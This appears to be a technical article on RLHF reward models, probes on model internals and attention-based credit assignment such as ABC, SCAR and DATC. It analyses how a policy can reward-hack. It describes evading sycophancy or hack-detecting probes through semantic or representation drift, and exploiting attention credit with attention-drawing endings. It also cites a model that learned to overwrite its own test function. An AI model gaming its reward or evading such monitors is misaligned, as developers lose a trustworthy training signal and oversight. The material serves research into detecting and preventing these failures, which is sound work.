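# Training signals drawn from reward model internals and the reward hacking they make possible

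## Reward models, their internal signals and how a policy can cheat them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it where a good answer is easier to recognise than to specify. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the procedure into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences to train a reward model, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The language model being trained is called the policy. The reward model is a second network, usually also built from a language model, that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number.

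The reward only approximates what people want. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built a coding task in which a 4-billion-parameter model learned, without being prompted, to overwrite the function that should have tested its code.

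Some training methods use a network's internals, meaning what it computes on the way to its output, as well as the output itself. For instance, a detector for sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) can use the reward model's internals to compute a penalty, which is subtracted from the reward. The internals provide information missing from the scalar reward, but the signal drawn from them has its own errors, which the policy can also exploit.

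### Training from preferences

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, with $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption here, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

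A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response, and a three-point lead to a 95% chance. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over the whole dataset. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and a reward of 4.2 means little without the alternatives' scores.

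The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy's weights. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) uses values of N up to 32 and treats N as a measure of optimisation strength. A larger N finds higher-scoring responses, including ones that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly.

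Changing the weights takes a gradient, and there is an obstacle: generating text means sampling tokens (words or pieces of words), and one cannot differentiate through a random choice between discrete tokens. Policy-gradient methods get around it. Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ writes $y$, leaving the prompt out of the notation, and let $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(y)]$ be the expected reward. Because $\nabla\pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$,

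$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

In practice one samples some responses, scores them, and makes each more likely in proportion to its score.

Practical algorithms replace the raw score with an advantage, which measures how much better a response did than expected. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gets the expectation from an extra network that predicts, at each token, the reward still to come. PPO also takes several gradient steps on each batch, and it stops updating on a token once the token's probability has moved more than a set fraction in the direction the advantage favours. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) doesn't use the extra network. It samples a group of responses to one prompt (16 in the experiments of Wong and colleagues), subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, divides by the group's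 standard deviation, and gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a detector's score is added to the reward and all 16 responses tie on the main reward, the division scales the differences in detector score to a standard deviation of one, however small they were, and those differences alone set the direction of the update.

Many recipes also include a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which discourages the policy from moving its output distribution away from that of a reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. KL divergence is the average log ratio between the two models' probabilities. Lambert notes that many pipelines for training reasoning models have switched the penalty off. Because two networks can assign the same probability to every token through different computations, a KL penalty restrains odd wording far more directly than unusual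 internal computations.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs no explicit reward model. It takes fixed pairs of a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$ and minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the reward. The preference labels can come from any source. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, sampled five replies to each toxic comment from a small model and scored them with a detector that read the model's internals. They labelled the reply with the lowest toxicity score as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected.

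### Activations, attention weights and probes

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) splits a language model into a backbone, which turns a sequence of tokens into a vector called the hidden representation, and an unembedding matrix, which turns that vector into a score for every possible next token. The backbone is a stack of layers, 32 in a typical 8-billion-parameter model. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, that every layer adds to. Activations are the values in these vectors at any layer.

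Inside a layer, an attention step mixes information from the vectors of earlier tokens into each token's vector. Attention weights set how much each earlier token contributes, and for any one token they are non-negative and sum to one. A layer runs several of these steps in parallel, so a single pass over a page of text produces a very large number of attention weights.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept from activations. The plainest kind is logistic regression,

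$$p = \sigma(v\cdot h + c),$$

where $h$ is the activation vector at some layer and the probe consists of a direction $v$ and an offset $c$. To fit one, a researcher runs the network over labelled examples, saves the activations and estimates $v$ and $c$ from them. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout, as in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), where a probe identified which of nine sentences the experimenters had injected into a model's activations. Fitting is cheap. Wehner and Fritz used 500 samples per toxicity probe and tried all 34 layers of their model before settling on layer 20. Other probes have a little more machinery, such as an attention step that decides which tokens to weigh most.

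A probe that predicts a concept well is evidence that the activations contain information about it, but the network may not use that information. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) reserve the claim that a network uses the information for cases where intervening on the representation changes the model's behaviour.

At a given cutoff, a detector's true positive rate is the share of bad responses it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of good responses it flags. Wong and colleagues set their probe's cutoff so that the false positive rate on validation data was 5%. Even at that rate, most flags can be wrong when hacks are rare, as they may be early in training. If one response in a hundred is a hack and the probe catches every hack, about five of every six flagged responses are good ones.

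AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all cutoffs. It equals the probability that a randomly picked positive example scores higher than a randomly picked negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Because it does not depend on the cutoff, it can be high even when a detector fails in use. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a probe fitted on a base model separates problems with a derivable answer, which should score above zero, from problems without one. After reinforcement learning, the same probe gave the underivable problems in ten runs average scores between +2 and +13, against +22 to +27 for the derivable ones. A cutoff at zero would pass both, even though the derivable problems still scored higher on average. In six other runs, where the original probe was less accurate to begin with, AUROC was between 0.895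 and 0.953. A penalty that switches on at a cutoff of zero would be useless when scores shift like this, but a GRPO advantage, which compares responses with one another, might still work.

### The reward head as a linear readout

In the standard design, a reward model's score is a linear function of one activation vector:

$$r = w\cdot h_{\text{last}} + b,$$

where $h_{\text{last}}$ is the final layer's activation at the last token. Lambert gives this as the most common implementation. *CRISP* (2026), which trains reward models for cultural propriety, uses the same form, with a randomly initialised $w$. Apart from the sigmoid, it is the formula for a probe. The resemblance becomes exact once the score goes into the preference loss, where the offset cancels:

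$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sigma\big(w\cdot(h_c - h_r)\big).$$

This is logistic regression on the difference between two activation vectors. Training only $w$ with the backbone frozen would produce a linear probe for human preference at the last layer. Developers of reward models usually train the backbone too, as *CRISP* does, so the activations also change to suit the readout.

Probes can also do a reward model's job. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) fitted linear probes for human preference at every layer of several models. Accuracy peaked in the middle-to-late layers, above 75% on one preference dataset and around 60% on another with noisy labels. Models without preference training did about as well as models with it, which suggests that much of the information a reward head uses is already in the activations before reward training.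 *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) trained probes on single responses labelled good or bad instead of pairs. Some of these responses came from preference datasets, with preferred responses labelled good and rejected ones bad.

The difference between "the reward" and "internals" is smaller than it sounds. A reward head and a sycophancy probe can be the same mathematical object. They differ in the layer they read, the data they are trained on, and how developers use the result.

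The choice of layer matters. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the final score splits exactly into one contribution per component, and projecting the stream onto $w$ at any depth shows how much of the score has built up. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) did this for two public reward models. In Skywork, the gap between preferred and rejected responses reached half its final size only about nine-tenths of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, it reached that point between 64% and 78% of the way through, with wide variation from pair to pair. The preference probes, which use a direction fitted at each layer, did well earlier than that, though in different models. A mid-layer probe can probably pick up information that does not show up along the reward head's direction until late. Nadaf also compared each component's contribution to the score with the effect of swapping that component's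 activations between two responses. The rank correlation was −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM. A large contribution did not indicate causal importance in these models, which is a reason to be careful with any training signal that treats a reading from the internals as an explanation of the score.

ArmoRM and attention weights are exceptions to the linear picture. ArmoRM has 19 separate objectives and a gate that weighs them differently for each prompt, so it has no single $w$. Attention weights are a by-product of computing the score. They are not fitted to labels for a concept and do not measure how good the response is. Training uses them to divide credit for the score among the tokens.

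Prasad and colleagues see the simplicity of probes as an advantage. They argue that a large reward model can fit many different functions to the same limited data, which leaves it brittle and open to hacking, while a small probe on existing activations has few functions to choose from. This argument is reasonable for fitting the data but less reassuring when a policy is optimised against the probe. A simple probe also makes simple, systematic mistakes, and the policy needs only one kind of text that the probe reliably misclassifies.

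### Two terms in the gradient

The policy-gradient formula above assumed that $R(y)$ depends on the text alone. If the reward comes from a probe on the policy's own activations, it depends on the policy's weights as well, and the same text can score differently as training goes on. Write it $R_\theta(y)$. Then $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)R_\theta(y)$, and the product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{sampling term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{direct term}}.$$

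*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess et al., 2015) proved a general version for any mixture of random and deterministic steps, and *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Weber, Heess et al., 2019) states it in nearly this form. The sampling term changes which texts the policy writes, while the direct term changes the scores that fixed texts receive. For a penalty $R_\theta = -\lambda(v\cdot h_\theta(y)+c)$, following the direct term moves the activations for the same text against the probe's direction $v$.

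A toy case shows why this is dangerous. Suppose the policy hacks with probability $p$, a hack earns 1 minus the probe's score $s$, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 on average. Then

$$J = p(1-s) + 0.5(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = 0.5 - s, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial s} = -p.$$

With $s = 0.8$, the derivative in $p$ is −0.3 and training discourages hacking. The derivative in $s$ is also negative as long as any hacking remains, so an optimiser that can change $s$ will lower the probe's score on hacks. Once $s$ falls below 0.5, the derivative in $p$ becomes positive and training encourages hacking.

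The direct term enters the update only in some arrangements. When a frozen copy supplies the activations, $R$ does not contain $\theta$, so the term is zero and the weights can affect the reward only through the text. Schulman and colleagues describe such a path as "blocked" by the sampled variable, which here is the text.

When the probe reads the policy's own activations but the training code records its output as a plain number, the update omits the direct term of the gradient. Programmers call this operation a stop-gradient, which Weber and colleagues define as a function that returns its input unchanged and has zero gradient everywhere. PPO and GRPO treat rewards this way by default, so in this case they do not follow the full gradient of $J$.

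The direct term is present when the developer differentiates through the probe. Wehner and Fritz did this in a second experiment, where they added $\lambda$ times the probe's toxicity probability to the ordinary next-token loss and let gradients pass through the probe into the language model. The text came from a fixed dataset, so there was no sampling term and the probe affected training only through the direct term. The probe's own weights were frozen, but a frozen probe on a changing network offers none of the protection that a frozen copy of the network does.

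(The KL penalty also depends on $\theta$, so one might worry about its direct term. That term is $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)]$, which equals zero because probabilities always sum to one. A probe's score enjoys no such identity.)

Even without the direct term, every update made to change the text also changes the activations, because the same weights produce both. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked these changes with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features that each respond to a recognisable pattern. Many features rose steadily with the training reward. They responded mostly to newlines, markdown and the boundaries between reasoning steps, and one that fires on paragraph breaks had a correlation of 0.93 with the reward.

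Training can also make a concept harder for probes to detect as a side effect, even when no probe is used in training. Wehner and Fritz ran DPO on labels from an ordinary text classifier. Afterwards, toxicity probes fitted before training had an AUROC of 0.866, and probes fitted after training had an AUROC of 0.770. Both figures were lower than in the run that used a probe's labels (0.938 and 0.926), but the comparison between the two runs is weak evidence because it rests on a single random seed.

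At any given step, identical texts with identical prompts produce identical activations and so identical scores. The sampling term therefore cannot favour one internal representation of a text over another, though researchers disagree about how much this protects a probe in practice.

### Routes to a higher score

Wong and colleagues separate two ways of getting past a probe. Semantic evasion means writing text that the probe misjudges because of errors it already had before training. Representation evasion means a change in the trained model's own activations that makes the probe misread the same text. To tell them apart, one runs the probe twice on each response, once on the original model's activations, giving $s_0(y)$, and once on the trained model's, giving $s_\theta(y)$:

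$$s_\theta(y) = s_0(y) + \big[s_\theta(y) - s_0(y)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the representation drift. A hack with $s_0 = 0.2$ is semantic evasion, because the probe would have missed it even at the start of training. A hack with $s_0 = 0.9$ and $s_\theta = 0.3$ has a drift of −0.6, and the probe would have caught it on the original model's activations. Drift alone does not prove evasion, since a side effect can shift all scores together, as the upward shift in *Honesty Is a Race* illustrates. A fall concentrated on bad responses is the suspicious pattern.

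Every learned reward, including an ordinary scalar one, is open to some form of semantic evasion, because every reward model misjudges some text. A probe adds a different set of errors. In the surrogate reward of Papadatos and Freedman, $\hat R = R - \lambda S$, the sycophancy score $S$ can be negative, so a response that the probe rates as extremely unsycophantic gets a bonus that $R$ alone would not give. Whether a policy finds such text has to be tested empirically.

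A policy can also exploit a reward model's attention weights. Suppose a trainer splits a response's reward $r$ among its tokens as $r_t = a_t r$, where $a_t$ is the attention weight on token $t$ and the weights sum to one. The split adds no reward, because the total is still $r$ and RLHF normally does not discount later rewards, but it changes which tokens the update reinforces. The policy's wording affects where the reward model's attention falls, so a phrase that draws attention can get credit that another part of the response earned. If the trainer discounts later rewards or adds an attention-based bonus to $r$, wording can also raise the total.

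| Arrangement | Direct term | Routes left open |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar from a separate reward model | Zero | Text the reward model misjudges |
| Best-of-N with a probe on a frozen network | No update takes place | Misjudged text, within what the unchanged policy already writes |
| DPO on a frozen copy's probe verdicts | Zero | Pairs the probe labels wrongly |
| PPO or GRPO with a probe on a frozen copy | Zero | Misjudged text, including new kinds the policy finds during training |
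| PPO or GRPO with a probe on the policy's own activations | Dropped | Misjudged text; changed activations, arising through text-driven updates |
| Loss differentiated through a probe into the policy | Present | Changed activations, by direct gradient; misjudged text too, if the policy writes the text |
| Reward divided by a frozen reward model's attention weights | Zero | Misjudged text; wording that attracts credit |

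The entry for the policy's own activations is the least settled, though Wong and colleagues measured representation drift in those activations under ordinary penalties, with no gradient passing through the probe.

DPO on stored verdicts gives the policy less opportunity to exploit the probe than any other setup that changes the weights. The policy cannot test new text against the probe during training, so it can only learn mistakes that are already in the dataset. Fresh rounds of sampling and labelling would let it test new text.

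Scoring responses with a frozen copy of the model prevents the policy from earning reward through representation evasion, but only during training. Prasad and colleagues score responses on the base model's activations while they train, then run the same probes on the trained policy to choose among its samples. Any drift in the policy's activations, whether or not it is a side effect of training, can then affect the scores.

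## Attention weights used to divide the reward among tokens

A reward model returns one number for a response that may be hundreds of tokens long. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of those tokens contributed to that number. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called Attention Based Credit (ABC) in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It uses a frozen reward model's attention weights to divide the reward among the tokens.

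### How the method splits the reward

The reward head reads the activation at the last token, so ABC takes the final layer's attention weights from that position. It averages them over the layer's parallel attention steps, discards the weights on the prompt and rescales the rest to sum to one. Let $a_t$ be the resulting weight on token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens and reward $r$. The token receives

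$$r_t = \beta\,a_t\,r + (1-\beta)\,r\,\mathbf{1}[t=T],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[t=T]$ equals 1 for the last token and 0 for the others. With $\beta=0$ the last token receives the whole reward, as in ordinary RLHF. With $\beta=1$ attention alone decides the split. The policy and the reward model need the same tokeniser, or the weights would not line up with the policy's tokens.

Spreading the reward across tokens simplifies the task of PPO's value network, which predicts the reward still to come. If the whole reward arrives at the end, the network must learn to predict it from hundreds of tokens away. In the dialogue runs of Chan and colleagues, the value network's prediction loss was much lower under ABC.

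The experiments covered three tasks. GPT-2 wrote positive film reviews, scored by a sentiment classifier. A 6-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter model answered single questions from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. The table gives the average reward over training, with 95% confidence intervals, so the results reflect both how quickly the model learned and how good its final policy was.

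| Task | ABC | Ordinary RLHF | Even split over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 |
| Summaries | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 |
| Dialogue | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 |

The even split spreads the reward without using attention, so comparing it with ABC shows how much attention adds. On dialogue, the even split achieved about 86% of ABC's gain over ordinary RLHF, and on summaries its interval overlaps ABC's. Attention made a large difference only on film reviews, the task with the smallest model. When Chan and colleagues required the reviews to be 140–160 tokens long, ordinary RLHF often collapsed, but the even split was as stable as ABC. A language-model judge preferred ABC's dialogue answers to those of ordinary RLHF 69% of the time, but Chan and colleagues reported no such comparison between ABC and the even split.

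### Whether the best policy stays the same

Chan and colleagues claim that any policy optimal for ABC's rewards is also optimal for the original reward. This matters because extra rewards often backfire. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a bicycle-riding robot that earned reward for moving towards a goal and collected it without limit by riding in small circles.

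In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one kind of extra reward is safe. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and at each step pay the change in potential:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and ABC sets it to 1. A robot that rides in a circle then gains no net shaping reward, because it returns to the potential it started from. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards sum to the final potential minus the initial one. The theorem requires the potential to depend only on the state. Forbes and colleagues add that where episodes end, the final potential must be set to zero, or the agent can gain reward by choosing where to stop.

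In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The proof for ABC sets the potential of a partial response to $r$ times the attention weight accumulated up to that point, so each new token adds $a_t r$. But $r$ and the weights come from the finished response, so Chan and colleagues let the policy complete the text. If the policy always picks its most likely token, every partial response has exactly one completion. But the policy must sample other tokens to explore. When it does, the potentials before and after the sampled token refer to different completions, and their difference is no longer $a_t r$. The final potential is also $r$, not zero.

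The claim is still true, for a simpler reason. Without discounting, the token rewards always add up to $r$, so each policy's expected reward stays the same and so does the best policy. This argument also holds for $\beta=1$, where Chan and colleagues say their proposition fails.

We can infer little about training from the guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same, though. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that, for reward shaping in general, even a valid potential preserves only the set of optimal policies, and a bad one can slow learning by any amount. ABC also has a more specific problem, caused by how PPO uses token rewards.

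### Credit without a better response

PPO credits a token only with the rewards that arrive from that token onwards. This is normally a harmless economy. Rewards paid earlier cannot depend on a token the policy had not yet chosen, so on average they contribute nothing to that token's update:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_u\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big] = 0 \quad\text{for } u<t,\ \text{if } r_u \text{ depends only on } y_{<t}.$$

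ABC violates the condition because a later token can change an earlier token's reward. The reward for token $u$ is $a_u r$ (taking $\beta=1$), and neither factor is known until the response is complete. Dropping the earlier rewards therefore biases the gradient. If PPO kept them, the split would have no effect, because every token would be credited with the sum of all the token rewards, which is $r$, as in ordinary RLHF.

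This example of what the bias can do comes from analyzing the algorithm, not from an observed exploit. A three-token response has a reward of 1, with $\beta=1$. With an ordinary last token, the attention weights are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). With a different last token that receives more attention, the weights are (0.2, 0.1, 0.7), and the reward is still 1.

| Token | Own reward, ordinary ending | Own reward, attention-drawing ending | Credit with later rewards, ordinary | Credit with later rewards, attention-drawing |
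|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The last token's credit rises from 0.2 to 0.7 although the response is no better. The first two tokens receive less reward of their own, but their credit does not fall, because PPO also credits each token with the rewards that come after it.

PPO subtracts the value network's prediction before it updates, and one might hope that this removes the effect. It doesn't. If the policy chooses the two endings equally often, the network learns to predict 0.45 at that point, and the advantages are −0.25 for the ordinary ending and +0.25 for the other. PPO makes the attention-drawing ending more likely. Under ordinary RLHF both advantages would be zero. (PPO also has a setting, λ, for how far to rely on predicted later rewards, and the paper's hyperparameter tables omit it.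 Nothing comes after the last token, so the result is the same for any λ.)

An ending can also earn more for its last token when it makes the response worse. Suppose the attention-drawing ending lowers the reward to 0.8. Its last token earns $0.56\beta + 0.8(1-\beta)$, while the ordinary ending's last token earns $0.2\beta + (1-\beta)$, so the worse ending earns more whenever $\beta$ exceeds about 0.36. In the film-review task, Chan and colleagues found that reward rose steadily with $\beta$ and was highest around $\beta=1$, where the bias is largest.

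The direction of the incentive also depends on the arbitrary constant that preference training leaves undetermined in a reward model's scores. Subtracting 2 from every score makes the example's reward −1. The last token then earns −0.2 with the ordinary ending and −0.7 with the attention-drawing one, so PPO favours endings that leave more of the negative reward on earlier tokens. The value network absorbs such a constant in ordinary RLHF, but under ABC the constant changes what the policy learns.

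It is unclear how much this happens in practice. Total reward was higher under ABC than under ordinary RLHF, so the bias did not ruin training. But a reward curve would not reveal an ending that attracts attention without lowering the reward. Chan and colleagues worry that a method designed to optimise the reward better could also overfit the reward model more. They saw no sign of this, but say they did not explore it fully. No known study directly tests whether a policy learns to attract attention. A simple test would track the share of attention on the last few tokens during training and compare it with the share in a run that uses the even split.

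Some evidence suggests that reward models would be susceptible. *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* (Zang, 2025) divided each prompt and response into ten equal stages and measured where a reward model's attention fell. Attention accumulated fairly steadily in sequences the model judged correctly, but jumped in the late stages of those it misjudged. Masking the text from the front barely changed accuracy until about 80% of it was masked. Zang uses "attention hacking" to mean that a reward model misallocates its attention, not that a policy exploits this.

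The bias disappears if a token's credit is final as soon as the policy writes the token. *RED* (2024) does this by running the reward model on every partial response and crediting each token with the change in score. The score of a partial response depends only on the text so far, as the shaping theorem requires of a potential. The credits from token $t$ onwards add up to the final score minus the score just before token $t$, and later tokens cannot change that earlier score. The drawback is that a reward model trained on complete responses has to score partial ones.

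### Attention as a measure of contribution

ABC assumes that tokens that receive a lot of attention contributed a lot to the score. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons to doubt this. First, attention wasn't designed to apportion credit. Second, the final layer is only the last stage of a computation that runs through all the layers. Third, attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign, even if one phrase helped the response and another hurt it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this last limitation themselves.

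Cao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a generated film review that calls some scenes "disturbing to sit through" and ends by praising a "powerful and moving story". ABC assigned a large share of the credit to the final full stop and almost none to the words near the start.

Their alternative uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Here the members are pieces of the response, which can be tokens, phrases or sentences. A piece's value is the change in score when it joins the pieces already added, averaged over every order in which the pieces could be added. Individual values can be negative, and together they sum to the total reward. In the film review, the word "moving" received +4.0, and parts of the clause about disturbing scenes received negative credit. The exact calculation requires a score for every subset of pieces, so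 Cao and colleagues use an approximation whose computation grows with the square of the number of pieces.

SCAR earned more reward than ABC on all three tasks. On summaries, the average test reward was 1.60 for ordinary RLHF, 2.85 for ABC and 4.35 for SCAR. Language-model judges preferred SCAR to ABC in 60.3% of comparisons on summaries and 54.9% on instruction following, and preferred it to ordinary RLHF in 61.2% and 56.3%. SCAR beat the two baselines by nearly the same margin, which suggests ABC's answers were only slightly better than those of ordinary RLHF in these runs, despite their higher reward. That is hard to reconcile with the 69% that Chan and colleagues reported, though the comparison is indirect. Cao and colleagues switched to a different codebase for summaries because they had trouble reproducing the results.

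Shapley values do not remove the bias described above. The value of an early phrase depends on the phrases that follow it, so SCAR, like ABC, can assign credit only once the response is complete. SCAR also has to score text with phrases missing, which Cao and colleagues list as a limitation.

The doubts about attention go back to an older debate in natural language processing. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace argued that one can often replace a model's attention weights with very different ones and get the same prediction. Defenders replied that a model can have more than one reasonable explanation, and that whether attention weights count as one depends on what the explanation is for. One problem is that by the final layer, the vector at a full stop already contains information from the sentence before it, so a high weight there may be a sign that the sentence mattered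 but doesn't identify which word to reinforce.

### Later ways to divide the credit

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, question whether the reward should be divided so finely. They argue that people judge claims and sentences, and that a single noisy score for the whole response gives little information about individual tokens. Their method first divides the reward among sentences, based on how the score changes when each sentence is replaced with variants, and then makes limited adjustments within each sentence. GPT-4o-mini preferred its responses in 51.5% of comparisons with ABC and ABC's in 38.0%. With a reward model as judge, the gap was narrower, 48.7% to 43.8%. At higher learning rates, training collapsed under methods that assign credit token by token, which they attribute to amplified noise. They do not report testing whether the collapsed policies had also learned to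 attract credit.

The method may have a weakness of its own. A small network sets the weights within each sentence and is trained alongside the policy on the policy's loss. Under the objective as written, when a sentence's reward is positive, this network can lower the loss by moving weight to tokens to which the policy already assigns high probability, without improving anything else. This is a version of the direct term from the previous section, with the credit weights in place of a probe's score. However, clipping limits how far the weights can move.

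Attention can also come from the policy itself. Chan and colleagues tried this on film reviews and got about the same reward as ordinary RLHF. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more success on mathematics problems, where a program checks the final answer. The paper argues that raw attention gives too much credit to tokens near the answer and too little to early premises. Its system, FlowTracer, treats attention as a network of routes from question to answer, discards the routes that never reach the answer, and multiplies the update by 1.5 for the 40% of tokens that carry the most traffic. For an 8-billion-parameter model limited to about a thousand tokens, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 39.4% with GRPO, 41.3% with plain attention and 43.4% with FlowTracer.

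Many of the high-traffic tokens were punctuation marks and line breaks. Boosting only these delimiters in a smaller model raised accuracy from 37.1% to 38.8%, most of the way to the full method's 39.4%. When Dong and colleagues blocked attention to the 20% of tokens with the most traffic, the answer changed 45.9% of the time, compared with 29.5% for a random 20%. Delimiters apparently carry information that the model uses, which complicates the earlier example of the full stop in the film review. A policy can also produce them very easily, but adding more would not raise the total, because FlowTracer always boosts a fixed share of the tokens.

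Two other methods replace attention with gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the score. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of swapping each token for a neutral padding token. It applies this to process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 48.0% with a reward for correct answers alone, 50.6% with step scores added and 53.8% with the step scores divided among tokens.

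Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* that a token's weight should depend not only on how much the token affects the score, but also on whether GRPO's change to its probability would raise the reward. Their method, DATC, uses the frozen reward model's gradient to find the change in the policy's next-token probabilities that would raise the score fastest. It then gives more weight to tokens where GRPO pushes the probabilities in the same direction. A 14-billion-parameter base model trained with DATC won 49.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a benchmark judged by a language model, compared with 37.4% when trained with GRPO. With an instruction-tuned model, the gain was under one point.

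Attention weights have a size but no direction, so DATC's ablations are relevant to them. When Hu and colleagues kept the size of each token's effect but ignored its direction, the win rate fell to 1.5%, lower than before reinforcement learning. When they shuffled the weights among the tokens of each response, it fell to 32.6%, below GRPO's equal weights. Wu and colleagues instead found that ignoring the sign did slightly better (53.8%) than using it (52.6%). The most likely explanation is that their method gives every token the full step reward and adds only a modest bonus, so a misplaced bonus does little damage. They say they kept the full reward for this reason. The tasks also differed, and in Hu and colleagues' own comparison, Wu and colleagues' method did about as well as GRPO.

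RED won only 13.2% in that comparison, even though later text cannot change the credits it assigns. Avoiding this bias is evidently not enough if the scores of partial responses are poor. However, RED was designed for algorithms other than GRPO.

Most of these methods limit how much credit one token can collect. DATC caps a token's weight at four times the average. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026), which divides several rewards at once, gives every token a minimum share and caps the reallocated part when several rewards concentrate on the same tokens. Only *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) connects such limits with reward hacking. It uses attention to weight tokens in DPO and argues that the heavily weighted ones are "highly susceptible to reward hacking" because they dominate the implied reward. It therefore scales the KL penalty by the same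 weights, so that moving away from the reference model is penalized most on those tokens.

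## A sycophancy probe inside the reward model

Papadatos and Freedman trained a probe to detect sycophancy from the reward model's activations, then subtracted the probe's score from the reward. This changes the total reward, whereas ABC and its successors only redistribute it.

Annotators often prefer answers that agree with them, so a reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward agreement. Papadatos and Freedman focused on feedback sycophancy, where a model praises writing the user likes and criticises writing the user dislikes. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that this kind of sycophancy increases under both RLHF and best-of-N sampling.

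### Training the probe

The probe is a logistic regression on activations from one layer of the reward model. The activations are taken at the answer letter for multiple-choice questions and averaged over the whole response for open-ended ones. The training data came from four small datasets.

| Dataset | Examples | Labelled sycophantic | Labelled not sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey questions about language research | 100 | Agrees with the user's opinion | Disagrees |
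| Sentiment of film-review snippets | 100 | Repeats the user's wrong classification | Gives the right one, whether or not the user did |
| Open-ended questions | 106 | Answer that GPT-4 wrote to be sycophantic | Answer that GPT-4 wrote not to be |
| Feedback on poems the user likes or dislikes | 92 | Matches the user's opinion | More neutral |

The training data includes film reviews because the survey questions alone would train a probe to penalise any agreement, even agreement that the earth is round. The poems have no similar safeguard, so praise for a poem the user likes counts as sycophantic however good the poem is. Because the alternative is always neutral feedback, a probe could do well on these examples by detecting a neutral tone and ignoring the user's opinion. The other datasets discourage that shortcut, but the final test is also on poems.

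Papadatos and Freedman trained a probe at every layer and chose layer 16, where accuracy on held-out examples was 94%. On political quiz questions, a type that was not in the training data, sycophantic answers scored 2.9 higher on average than the others. On new poems, the difference was 3.2.

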